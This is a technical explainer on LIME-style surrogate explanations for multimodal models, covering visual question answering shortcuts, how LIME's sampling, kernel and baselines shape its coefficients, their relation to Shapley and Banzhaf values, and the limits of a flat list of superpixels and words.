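# LIME-style local surrogate explanations and multimodal inputs

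## Explaining one prediction of a model that takes several kinds of input

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a method for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. It removes parts of the input at random, records how the output changes, and summarizes the changes as a weight for each part. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method and tried it on models that take either text or images. Many models now take both, or combine them with sound, laboratory values or other data. Each kind of input is called a modality, and a model that takes more than one is multimodal.

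*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed visual question answering, a task in which a model receives a photograph and a free-form question about it and returns a short answer. Suppose the photograph shows a beach, the question is "How many red umbrellas are on this beach?", and the model answers "2". A user may want to know which pieces of the input mattered, perhaps the image patches showing the umbrellas, perhaps a red towel, perhaps the word "many". The user may also want to know which modality mattered, that is, whether the answer depended on the photograph at all or would have been the same given the question alone.

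A list of important pieces does not show how much each modality mattered. A heat map with two bright umbrellas ranks the parts of the photograph only against each other, so the umbrellas would be brightest even if the whole photograph had barely changed the output. In *LEMON*, Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026) criticize most explanation tools for either handling only one modality or producing a separate explanation for each, which leaves users unable to tell whether one modality dominated the prediction.

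### High scores from one modality

The distinction matters in practice because a model can score well while its answers depend on only one of its inputs. *VALSE* (Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues, 2021) calls this unimodal collapse.

The problem is about as old as visual question answering. Agrawal and colleagues had told their question writers to ask only questions that required the image, but the writers could see the photographs and asked about things that were in them, such as clock towers. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) measured the effect on scores in *Making the V in VQA Matter*. Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was correct 87% of the time, and "2" was correct for 39% of the questions that began "How many". A model that received only the questions scored 48% overall, against 60% for the best of three models that also received the images. Goyal and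 colleagues then had people look for a second, similar photograph with a different answer to the same question. On the data balanced in this way, the best model fell to 54% without retraining.

Larger models still have this problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran four leading models from late 2025 on six image and video benchmarks without the images and videos, and did not tell the models that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of the accuracy they reached with the visual input. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it outscored the large multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

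Figures like these should be discounted somewhat, because a ratio of accuracies includes lucky guesses, and a model that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested five models without the image and found that at least one of them answered correctly on 46% of 4,751 questions. The share was 61% for multiple-choice questions, where at least one of five models guessing blindly would have been right on 70%. It was 17.5% for open-ended questions, where luck hardly helps. Results also depend on the benchmark. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) used carefully worded questions, on which six open-weight models scored between 1 and 9% without the image. With the image, the same models scored 40 to 69% on the easiest version of those questions.

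Models seem to depend on the image to varying degrees, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use it. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) found that seven open models dropped to near chance without an image. Yet on a yes/no test about which objects a photograph contains, two models lost only about 3% after the experimenters deleted three-quarters of the encoded pieces of the image. When the experimenters replaced the object being asked about with something unrelated, six models still answered "yes" in 27 to 63% of cases. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) blurred images step by step and found that many predictions stayed the same throughout and still received credit.

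Accuracy does not show how much a model relied on each kind of input for a single answer. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) point out in *MM-SHAP* that even the drop in accuracy after removing the image can mislead. If a model miscounts the umbrellas in a photograph and still gets the count wrong without it, accuracy does not drop, though the model may have relied on the photograph when it had it. They also found that some models rely more on the text and others more on the image.

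Which modality a model relies on matters most when an input goes missing in use. Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse*, study the same phenomenon in models that combine any number of modalities, and warn that such a model can fail completely if it loses the modality it relies on. If the missing modality is one the model was ignoring, the failure is harder to notice. Asadi and colleagues give the example of a skin photograph that fails to upload, where the model may still suggest melanoma.

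### LIME and the local surrogate

Ribeiro and colleagues started from a related worry about accuracy. One of their text classifiers distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, partly by relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host" that have nothing to do with either subject. Its accuracy was only 57% on web pages about the same subjects. They wanted users to be able to spot this kind of problem by looking at individual predictions from any model.

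A LIME-style explainer is model-agnostic, which means that it uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so the same procedure can explain a decision tree or a large neural network. Its explanations are local, which means that they describe the model's behaviour near one particular input and may fail elsewhere. They are expressed in interpretable units, pieces of the input that a person can recognise and the explainer can switch on or off. The units are usually words in a text and, in an image, superpixels, which are small patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The model may compute with something different, such as the long lists of numbers that stand for words inside a neural network.

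To explain one prediction, LIME fits a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box on altered versions of a single input. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) describe the default procedure for images in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* LIME divides the image into superpixels and randomly keeps or removes each one with equal probability. It records these choices in a mask, a list with a one for each superpixel kept and a zero for each one removed. The black box still needs a complete image, so LIME fills each removed superpixel with a baseline, by default that superpixel's own average colour. It does this 1,000 times and records the black box's output each time. It then fits the surrogate, a linear model that predicts the output from the mask, giving more weight to samples that keep more of the original image. The surrogate has one coefficient per superpixel, and the user typically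 sees the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

In one of the original LIME experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier in effect learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample was small, and because the same students answered twice, some of the change may have come from a second look at the photographs. The students also had to recognise for themselves that the patches LIME marked had snow in common.

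LIME has since become a standard tool. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted more than 21,000 papers that had cited it by January 2025, and their survey, *Which LIME should I trust?*, sorts LIME's many variants.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The best-known alternative is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among several players. Here the players are units. Suppose an input has just two units, a superpixel that shows the umbrellas and the word "umbrellas". The model's output for the answer "2" is 0.10 with both masked, 0.20 with only the superpixel present, 0.40 with only the word, and 0.90 with both.

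There are two orders in which to switch the units on. If the superpixel comes first, it adds 0.10 and the word then adds 0.70. If the word comes first, it adds 0.30 and the superpixel then adds 0.50. A unit's Shapley value is its average added effect over all orders:

- superpixel: (0.10 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.30
- word: (0.70 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.50

The two Shapley values sum to 0.80, the rise from 0.10 to 0.90. On their own, the units add 0.10 and 0.30, for a total of 0.40. The other 0.40 is an interaction, the difference between the units' joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley value splits it evenly between them.

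Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the explanation method SHAP on this value. They also showed that SHAP and LIME are closer relatives than they look. Both mask units, and both describe the output as a starting value plus one number for each unit present. One version of SHAP even fits a linear formula to masked samples, as LIME does. The difference lies in how much weight each masked sample gets in the fit. For an input of four units the weights come out like this:

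| Units removed, out of four | LIME (default for images) | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

Only the proportions within a column matter. LIME gives a sample less weight the more of it is masked. SHAP gives a sample with one unit left the same weight as a sample with one unit removed, because a Shapley value averages over all orders of adding units, including those where a unit is added early, while most of the input is still masked. SHAP also requires the formula to match the model exactly on the full input and the fully masked input, which is why the values in the umbrella example sum to 0.80. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's weights as heuristic choices that do not recover the Shapley values, so LIME's coefficients need not add up this way.

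### Fifty superpixels and eight words

As a running example, suppose a segmentation program cuts the beach photograph into 50 superpixels. This number is realistic but a little low, since Garreau and Mardaoui illustrate LIME with an image of 72 superpixels and use about 100 in their experiments. The umbrella question has eight words, and most of the questions that Agrawal and colleagues collected had four to ten.

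The 50 image patches and eight words make 58 units, so each mask is a list of 58 ones and zeros. There are 2^58 possible masks, about 288 quadrillion, which is too many to try, so both LIME and SHAP work from a sample. LIME then returns one coefficient for each patch of beach, sea or umbrella and one for each word, but none for the photograph or the question as a whole.

Adding up the 50 coefficients and the eight coefficients separately and comparing the totals may not show how much each modality mattered. Parcalabescu and Frank make a similar comparison with Shapley values in their score MM-SHAP. The difficulty already appears in the two-unit example, where half of the rise in the output came from the superpixel and the word acting together. The Shapley formula splits that half equally between them because it treats all units alike, whichever modality they come from.

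## What a LIME coefficient measures

The size of a LIME coefficient depends on the model, but also on which masks LIME draws, what it puts in place of removed units, how it weights the samples and which output it records. Their effects are easiest to see with one modality, so the first example varies only the beach photograph and keeps the question about the umbrellas fixed.

### The procedure for a photograph

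By default, LIME makes superpixels with an algorithm called quickshift, which treats each pixel as a point with two coordinates for position and three for colour, and groups points that lie close together. Suppose this gives the 50 superpixels of the running example. For each mask, LIME independently keeps or hides each superpixel with equal probability.

The baseline determines what "removed" means. A patch of plain blue sky looks almost the same after LIME fills it with its own average colour, so its coefficient will be near zero however much the model relies on it. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) cut a photograph of a husky into 11 segments and covered all but one, each with its own average colour. The network still recognised an "Eskimo dog" with 77% probability, down from 83%. The edges between the covered segments had remained visible. When they used black instead, the top answer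 changed to "Siberian husky", at 59%.

Changing the fill colour does not always help. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight colours on a photograph of a band-aid, and LIME did not rank the band-aid first with any of them. It did when they used a generative model to fill the gaps with plausible background. Such a model can also undo the removal. In a photograph of rose hips, the model used a few leftover pixels at the edges to paint the rose hips back in, until the researchers widened the removed area by eight pixels.

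LIME sends each altered photograph to the black box together with the unchanged question, and records an output such as the probability of the answer "2". The rule that gives less altered photographs more weight in the fit is called the kernel:

weight = exp(−d² / 2ν²)

Here d is the cosine distance between the sample's mask and the all-ones mask of the intact photograph, and ν is the kernel width, 0.25 by default. For masks, this distance simplifies to 1 − √(share of superpixels kept), so the weight depends only on how many superpixels are missing, not which ones. A sample that keeps 40 of 50 superpixels gets a weight of 0.91, one that keeps 25 gets 0.50, and one that keeps 10 gets 0.09. In practice, about 97% of the masks keep between 18 and 32 superpixels, so their weights fall between 0.28 and 0.73.

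The last step is the fit. LIME looks for the intercept b₀ and the coefficients b₁ to b₅₀ that make the following quantity as small as possible, where z₁ to z₅₀ are the ones and zeros of a mask and the sum runs over all samples:

Σ weight × (output − b₀ − b₁z₁ − … − b₅₀z₅₀)² + λ(b₁² + … + b₅₀²)

LIME fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which minimizes the weighted squared error plus a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero. The penalty's weight, λ, is 1 by default. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) points out that a penalty of this size makes virtually no difference when there are thousands of samples. With 1,000 masks of 50 superpixels, it shrinks the coefficients by about 1%.

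These are the current program's defaults, but the original method of Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the removed superpixels, used Euclidean distance for images, and picked a limited number of units before fitting the final coefficients. Two studies that both report "LIME" results may therefore have computed somewhat different things.

LIME also samples differently for text. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) explains that LIME first picks how many distinct words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then picks which words. If a word occurs several times, LIME removes all its copies together. It draws 5,000 samples by default and uses the same kernel as for images.

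For the eight-word umbrella question, an eighth of the text samples lack exactly one word and another eighth lack all eight. If a coin toss decides whether to keep each of 50 superpixels, almost no samples will lack exactly one superpixel or all of them. An explainer that puts words and superpixels in one list has to choose a sampling scheme.

### The average effect of a unit

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that as the number of samples grows, the coefficients for an image converge to fixed values that depend on the model, the image and the settings, but not on which masks were sampled. The proof is little help in choosing the number of samples, because the number it requires grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and contains the factor e^(4/ν²), which is e^64 at the default kernel width ν. In their experiments on simple models, 1,000 samples were enough to get close to the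 predicted values.

The fixed values that the coefficients estimate are also linear in the model. If a black box is the sum of two simpler models, each of its coefficients is the sum of the corresponding coefficients for those models, apart from sampling noise and the small effect of the penalty.

The formula is simplest when the kernel is so wide that all samples count equally. The coefficient of unit j is then

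(mean output over masks with j on) − (mean output over masks with j off).

This works for the same reason a randomised experiment does. LIME keeps or removes each patch by an independent coin toss, so the photographs with a given umbrella patch and those without it have, on average, the same mix of other patches. The difference between the model's mean outputs for the two groups is the average effect of that patch. In effect, LIME runs 50 such experiments at once on the same 1,000 samples.

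Game theorists call this quantity the Banzhaf value, which was devised to measure voting power. It is the average amount the output rises when unit j is added, with equal weight on every possible combination of the other units. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves that an unweighted linear fit over all masks gives exactly the Banzhaf values, and credits the result to Hammer and Holzman (1992). *SPEX* (2025), which studies interactions between parts of a language model's input, uses this connection to compute Banzhaf values by fitting a ridge regression to uniformly drawn masks. This is nearly the same as image LIME without the kernel. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) also estimates the values with linear regression.

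*Stochastic Amortization* (2024) notes that Banzhaf and Shapley values differ only in how they weight the combinations. The Shapley value gives each size of combination the same total weight, so combinations of nearly none or nearly all of the units count as much, in total, as those with half. The Banzhaf value gives every combination the same weight, and with 50 units most combinations contain about half of them. With two units the Shapley and Banzhaf values are equal, so the superpixel and the word in the earlier example keep their values of 0.30 and 0.50.

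### Removing one unit from the intact input

In the two-unit example, the superpixel's coefficient of 0.30 is its Banzhaf value, the average of its effect when the word is present (0.50) and its effect when the word is missing (0.10). This differs from its leave-one-out effect, which is the drop in output when the superpixel alone is removed from the original input. Removing only the superpixel lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.40, a drop of 0.50. Removing only the word lowers it by 0.70.

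With 50 superpixels, the gap can be much larger. Most of the images in the average are missing about half their superpixels, so a coefficient mainly describes how the model behaves on heavily damaged images. But a user who asks what the model would do without one towel on the beach is asking about a nearly intact image.

A narrower kernel gives more weight to nearly intact inputs. According to *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), LIME gives the Banzhaf values when the kernel is very wide, and its coefficients approach the leave-one-out effects as the width approaches zero. The paper shows the second result by computation but does not prove it.

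At the default kernel width, the number of units determines whether the coefficients are closer to leave-one-out effects or Banzhaf values. With only two units, the fully masked input gets a weight of 0.0003, so it hardly affects the fit. The surrogate then passes almost exactly through the other three outputs, and the coefficients are about 0.50 and 0.70, which are the leave-one-out effects. With 50 superpixels, nearly all samples have similar numbers of superpixels missing and fairly similar weights, so the coefficients stay close to the Banzhaf values. The same paper found LIME close to Banzhaf for 10 to 25 units, with a kernel about 1.4 times as wide as the default.

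For a photograph, narrowing the kernel works poorly. Among 1,000 random masks of 50 superpixels, the mask that removes the fewest typically removes about 14. At a width of 0.05, even that mask has a weight of only about 0.01, and a mask that removes half the superpixels has a weight of about 0.00000004. The penalty then outweighs the samples and pushes every coefficient towards zero. Measuring the leave-one-out effects directly is easier and takes 51 queries, one for the intact photograph and one for each missing superpixel.

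The width can even change the sign of a coefficient. In a review that Mardaoui and Garreau examined, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. Both signs can be accurate, since a word may lower the output in a nearly complete text and raise it when most other words have been removed. Mardaoui and Garreau knew of no principled way to choose the width.

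### Two models with known answers

Garreau and Mardaoui also worked out the coefficients for two kinds of model simple enough that anyone can see what the explanation ought to be. The first is a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The coefficient of a superpixel is then

Σ (weight of the pixel) × (pixel value − baseline value),

summed over its pixels. This is exactly how much the output falls when LIME removes the superpixel, whatever else is missing. The kernel width makes no difference, and the Banzhaf value, the Shapley value and the leave-one-out effect all coincide.

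A LIME coefficient for an image region depends on more than how sensitive the model is to that region. In one test on a handwritten digit, the model had its largest weights in the lower right corner, but the image and the baseline were both black there, so LIME gave that superpixel a coefficient of zero. For tables of numbers, by contrast, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) found that LIME's coefficients for a linear model are proportional to the partial derivatives, that is, to how fast the output changes with each input. For a linear text classifier, Mardaoui and Garreau found coefficients of about 1.36 times each word's contribution. The factor is above one because their classifier rescales the remaining words whenever LIME deletes some.

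Large image networks are far from linear over the range of images that LIME uses. Garreau and Mardaoui built linear approximations of several networks from their gradients, averaged along a path between the photograph and its baseline version. They measured the overlap between each approximation's top five superpixels and LIME's top five as the number in both lists divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with a single hidden layer, but 0.35 over 1,000 photographs for InceptionV3, which has 159 layers. A random choice would give about 0.05.

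The second test model is a shape detector. It returns 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the baseline is black and the shape is spread over p superpixels. The detector can return 1 only when all p are on, so switching one of them can change the output only when the other p − 1 are on. That happens in one of every 2^(p−1) masks, so with a wide kernel each superpixel in the shape gets a coefficient of 1/2^(p−1). Superpixels outside the shape get zero.

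| Units that must all be present (p) | LIME for images | LIME for text | Shapley value | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1 |

Both LIME columns assume a wide kernel. The text column is for a model that returns 1 when p particular words are all present. Its values come from Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas, which reduce to 6/((p+1)(p+2)) for long texts. They are higher than the image values because text sampling more often leaves most of the words in place.

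At the default width, the image column hardly changes. With 50 superpixels, the values for two, three and four units become about 0.52, 0.27 and 0.14. The text column rises more, to about 0.63, 0.43 and 0.31, because text sampling produces many samples with few words removed, and the kernel gives these more weight.

How the segmentation cuts an object can therefore change its coefficients a great deal. If a detector responds only to a whole umbrella and the umbrella lies within one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1. If the same umbrella is split across four superpixels, each gets 0.125, for a total of 0.5, even though the model is the same and removing any one piece still makes it miss the umbrella. Garreau and Mardaoui note that the coefficient halves even if only a tiny part of the shape falls into a second superpixel.

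LIME can also give a large coefficient to a unit whose removal would not change the model's output. Mardaoui and Garreau consider a model that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". In a review with all three words, deleting any one of them leaves the output at 1, so every leave-one-out effect is zero.

LIME coefficients are linear in the model, so the coefficients for the rule can be found by adding and subtracting those of simpler detectors. The rule is the sum of two detectors, one for "food" and one for "about" together with "everything", minus a detector for all three words. With a wide kernel and a long review, the text column of the table gives "food" a coefficient of 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, and the other two words 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 each. Unlike the leave-one-out effects, these coefficients show that "food" is enough by itself and that the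 other two words together can replace it.

### Which output to explain

LIME needs a single number from the black box for each sample. For a classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues use the probability of one class, so a user who wants to explain several classes has to fit a surrogate for each. Sokol and Flach warn about overconfident models, whose probabilities are nearly always close to 0 or 1. With such a model, the surrogate for any class but the top one may depend heavily on which samples LIME draws.

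Two common alternatives are the logarithm of the probability p and the logit, log(p / (1 − p)). Both stretch out differences near zero, and the logit also does so near one. Neither is a linear function of the probability, so the coefficients for one target cannot simply be converted into those for another. The two-unit example shows how much the coefficients can change. Its probabilities were 0.10 with neither unit, 0.20 with the superpixel, 0.40 with the word and 0.90 with both.

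| Target | Banzhaf value of the superpixel | Banzhaf value of the word | Interaction as a share of the total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.30 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Logit | 1.71 | 2.69 | 41% |
| Log-probability | 0.75 | 1.45 | 5% |

On the log scale, almost none of the rise comes from the two units acting together. The superpixel alone doubles the probability and the word alone quadruples it. Together they multiply it by nine, close to the factor of eight expected if their effects were independent. Whether the image and the text "interact" therefore depends partly on the scale the user chooses for the output.

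Probabilities are easier to explain to a user, and they show whether the answer was ever likely. Log-probabilities suit models that combine independent pieces of evidence by multiplying, but they can give a lot of weight to changes that hardly matter, such as a fall in probability from one in a thousand to one in a million.

A model that generates text raises a further problem because its output is a sentence that may change completely from one mask to the next. A common solution is to keep the model's answer to the intact input and compute the probability of that answer for each altered input. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the small pieces in which models generate text, so one token that becomes very unlikely can dominate the score of a long answer. The score also doesn't show what the model would have written instead. If the answer "2"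 becomes less probable without the umbrellas, the user cannot tell whether the model would now answer "0" or "3".

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) develop this approach in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. Their method, MExGen, adapts LIME and SHAP to tasks such as summarising a document or answering questions about it. If the model's probabilities are available, MExGen can use the log-probability of the original answer. If only text is available, the model generates a new answer for each altered input, and MExGen measures how similar that answer is to the original.

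MExGen begins with large units such as sentences and splits only the most important ones into phrases or words, because documents are long and each query to a large model is expensive. Its version of LIME removes only a few units at a time, which keeps the altered documents readable, and the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of units. Removing so few units also makes the coefficients closer to leave-one-out effects than those of ordinary LIME, so the two methods' coefficients are not directly comparable.

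### Why repeated runs disagree

Because LIME draws its masks at random, two runs on the same photograph give different coefficients. As a rough estimate, if the surrogate is typically off by 0.2 in predicting the output for a mask, each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.013 with 1,000 samples. If 50 superpixels share a total rise of 0.8, the average coefficient is only 0.016. A superpixel with a coefficient of 0.2 will stand out in every run, but the order of superpixels with coefficients near the average is largely due to chance. Halving the standard error takes four times as many queries.

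Measurements roughly fit this account. Lindl and colleagues ran default LIME ten times on each of 100 photographs and compared how the runs ranked the top ten superpixels. The agreement was 0.889, where 1 means identical rankings. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) found much less agreement on scanned invoices, budgets and forms when they used quickshift, with an average rank correlation between runs of 0.43. The average was 0.79 with SLIC, another superpixel algorithm, and 0.98 with a plain four-by-four grid. Their study used a black baseline and a different kernel, so the exact figures may not carry over to photographs.

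The number of units seems to be an important cause of instability. Telnoff and colleagues also made units from blocks of text and divided the rest of the page with a grid. As they refined the grid from 4 by 4 to 30 by 10 cells, the correlation between runs fell from 0.84 to 0.62. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) found a similar pattern in predictions from sequences of logged events. For a neural network, LIME was clearly less stable on data sets with longer sequences (correlation −0.66). For a model built from decision trees, the correlation was only −0.16, so stability also depends on the black box.

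Knab and colleagues count several other problems as instability, including large changes in the explanation after a minor change to the input. A user who sees such a change cannot easily tell whether the explainer or the model caused it.

Of the 48 LIME variants in the main table of their survey, 20 are meant to improve stability. They change different steps of the procedure:

- S-LIME estimates how many samples a stable explanation needs.
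- DLIME uses real training examples similar to the input in place of random samples.
- GLIME draws its samples close to the original input, so it does not have to rely on the kernel to discount distant ones.
- BayLIME combines the samples with prior assumptions about the coefficients.
- OptiLIME searches for a kernel width that balances stability against how well the surrogate fits.

Several variants of LIME produce more consistent explanations across repeated runs. *ITL-LIME* (2025) compared variants on tabular data by measuring how much the selected features overlapped between runs. In one test, the overlap was 0.79 for ordinary LIME and 0.97 for S-LIME. In another, it was 0.87 for LIME, 0.99 for S-LIME and 1.00 for BayLIME. DLIME and the paper's own method, which both use real examples, scored 1.00 throughout.

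DLIME's perfect stability score is unsurprising because the method does not sample at random. Ordinary LIME would also score 1.00 if the user fixed the random seed, but its coefficients would be no more accurate. In BayLIME, a strong prior can make the coefficients more stable simply by reducing the influence of the samples.

Telnoff and colleagues give an example of a stable but poor explanation. When they combined the text blocks with a single unit for the rest of the page, the correlation between runs was fairly high, at 0.88. They then masked the units in order of importance and recorded how quickly the classifier's output fell. Lower scores are better on this test, and the combination scored 0.36, the worst of all the segmentations, while the text blocks alone scored 0.03.

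It is hard to say which repair works best, because many papers compare a new variant only with ordinary LIME, and Knab and colleagues found no public code for about half of the methods. The simplest remedies have clearer support: more samples reduce the random error predictably, and fewer units leave less to estimate. Larger units usually make the explanation coarser, although well-chosen ones can also reveal more. In Telnoff and colleagues' experiments, units that followed the page layout showed that the classifier was relying on printed identification codes, which superpixels often obscured.

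Taking more samples does not remove a coefficient's dependence on the choice of baseline, kernel or target. Even with unlimited samples, LIME would give the word "came" a negative coefficient at a kernel width of 0.1 and a positive one at 0.25, and both results would be stable.

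## One flat list of superpixels and words

To explain the photograph and the question together, LIME needs one mask that covers all 58 units of the beach example:

z ∈ {0,1}^K, where K = K_image + K_text = 50 + 8 = 58

The surrogate has an intercept and one coefficient per entry:

output ≈ b₀ + (b₁z₁ + … + b₅₀z₅₀) + (b₅₁z₅₁ + … + b₅₈z₅₈)

The brackets are only for the reader. The explainer must distinguish superpixels from words when it builds an altered input, because it paints over a superpixel but deletes a word. The fit uses only the ones and zeros, the outputs and the sample weights, so shuffling the 58 columns and refitting the surrogate to the same samples would give every unit the same coefficient as before.

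This feature space is flat because it puts units from all modalities in one list, without recording which modality each belongs to. Adding a third modality, such as a table of measurements, only makes the list longer. Qin and colleagues use "flat" as a criticism, because a user who wants to know how much the photograph mattered has to work it out from the coefficients of its superpixels.

None of the surrogate's 59 numbers represents the photograph or the question as a whole. This is true of any linear surrogate with one coefficient per unit. The surrogate also has no term for a patch and a word acting together, so the fit divides any joint effect between their separate coefficients.

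### Changing one modality at a time

The simplest alternative is to run LIME twice, once on the photograph with the question intact and once on the question with the photograph intact. Each run then has a shorter mask, of 50 or eight entries. The coefficients also have a different meaning, as the earlier example of an umbrella superpixel and the word "umbrellas" shows:

| | Superpixel | Word | Total |
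|---|---|---|---|
| One modality at a time | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Both together (wide kernel) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The separate run on superpixels leaves the question intact, so the word is always present and the superpixel gets its leave-one-out effect of 0.50. The joint run averages this with the superpixel's much smaller effect when the word is missing. The effects from the two separate runs add up to more than the actual rise of 0.80 because each includes the whole interaction of 0.40.

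Separate runs can also miss evidence that appears in both modalities. Suppose a classifier labels a social media post "happy" if the photograph shows a smile or the caption contains the word "happy", and a post has both. Removing only one doesn't change the classifier's output, so both runs return weights of zero. A joint run with a wide kernel gives the smile and the word weights of 0.50 each.

If the model just adds an image score and a text score, the two approaches agree, apart from sampling noise and the effect of the kernel. Otherwise they measure different things. A user who has asked about umbrellas and wants to know which parts of the photograph affected the answer should probably keep the question fixed. Comparing a patch with a word requires the joint run, because only that run estimates both coefficients from the same samples.

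Qin and colleagues report results for both approaches on visual question answering, measuring the average fall in the model's score when they removed units in order of importance. With CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, the fall was 2.05 for LIME on the image alone and 2.80 for LIME on the text alone, against 0.76 to 1.28 for three methods that rank all units together. With LXMERT, which answers questions directly, the joint methods produced the larger falls, 0.99 to 1.41 against 0.31 and 0.32 for the separate runs. The joint methods also differ from LIME in other respects, and Qin and colleagues sensibly do not rank the two groups against each other.

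### MusicLIME

In *MusicLIME*, Sotirou, Lyberatos and colleagues (2024) applied the flat list to songs. They trained a model to recognise a song's genre or emotion from its recording and lyrics. One network processes the sound, another processes the words, and a final layer predicts the genre or emotion from their outputs joined end to end.

MusicLIME cuts each clip into ten time segments and uses a source-separation program to split every segment into vocals, drums, bass and other instruments. This gives 40 audio units, such as the drums in the third segment. Each word of the lyrics is another unit. MusicLIME puts all the units into one vector of ones and zeros, makes 5,000 altered versions of the song and fits a linear surrogate.

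The researchers had about 60,000 songs with 30-second clips, and kept the artists in the test set separate from those in the training set. The model's accuracy depended on what it received:

| Task | Lyrics only | Audio only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion (nine classes) | 32.3% | 48.3% | 48.5% |
| Genre (nine classes) | 45.1% | 53.8% | 57.3% |

They then averaged the size of each unit's coefficients over many songs to find the ten most important features for each genre. The list for hip hop was mostly words, the list for punk was mostly audio features, and the list for pop was a mixture. The lists for emotions were mostly audio features, which is consistent with lyrics improving emotion recognition accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

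These results are plausible, but the top-ten lists are weak evidence about whole modalities. The averages come from 128 songs, or about 14 per genre if the genres were equally common. A word's average covers only the songs in which it has a nonzero coefficient, so a word from a single song can enter the list because of one large coefficient. Vocals and drums occur in most songs, so their averages are less likely to be extreme. This difference would favour words, though it cannot explain why audio came out ahead for punk.

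Sotirou and colleagues had a related problem when they tried a second way of averaging, which gives less weight to features that matter for many classes. They thought it gave audio features too little importance, because "vocals" covers both soothing singing and screaming and so matters to many genres for different reasons, while a word is much more specific. So they kept the plain average.

MusicLIME puts words and sounds on one scale, which separate explanations cannot do as directly. The researchers also say it reveals how audio and lyrics interact, but its surrogate is linear, so it has no coefficient for an interaction between, for example, a shouted vocal and a violent word. They had not yet tested the explanations with listeners but planned a survey.

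### Masks without a photograph

The missing coefficient is the most visible gap in a flat list. Modalities can also be missing from the sampling, the kernel and the selection of units, depending on how a program implements LIME.

Suppose the explainer removes each of the 58 units independently with probability 1/2, as LIME does for images. All eight words disappear with probability (1/2)^8, or 1 in 256, so about four masks in 1,000 contain no text. All 50 superpixels disappear with probability (1/2)^50, or about 1 in 1.1 quadrillion. At 1,000 masks per explanation, a user would have to explain about a trillion predictions to expect one mask without the photograph.

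The four masks without text typically also remove half of the photograph, so they do not show what the model does with the photograph alone. A mask that removes the whole question and nothing else has a probability of (1/2)^58.

LIME's sampling for text removes whole modalities far more often, because it is as likely to remove nearly all units as only a few. From the rule that Mardaoui and Garreau describe, it follows that a particular group of m units in a list of K disappears completely with probability

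(K + 1) / (K(m + 1)).

If the number of features to remove is drawn uniformly from 1 to 58, and that many are then picked at random, the chance that a sample removes all eight words is 59 / (58 × 9), or 11.3%. The chance that it removes all 50 superpixels is 59 / (58 × 51), or 2.0%. Ribeiro and colleagues originally described this kind of sampling for images too, so the coin toss for each superpixel is a feature of the current program.

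These masks are not very informative about single modalities either, because most of them remove nearly the whole input. Of the masks that remove the whole photograph, 86% also remove every word, and most of the others keep just one. The masks that remove all the text keep an average of only five of the 50 superpixels.

This matters little for a nearly linear model, where the effect of removing 50 superpixels is the sum of their 50 separate effects. It can matter a great deal for a model that needs only some of the photograph. Suppose a model recognises a beach if any one of ten patches of sand is visible. If a coin toss decides whether each patch is kept, a given patch makes a difference only when the other nine are missing, which happens in one mask in 512, so its coefficient is about 0.002. The model still depends completely on the photograph, because its output falls from 1 to 0 when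 all the sand is gone, but only about one mask in 1,000 removes all ten patches.

The usual check on the surrogate would not help much. The LIME package returns R², which measures how closely the linear formula fits only the masked samples that LIME drew. If none of those masks removed the photograph, even a perfect R² is no evidence about what the model does without it.

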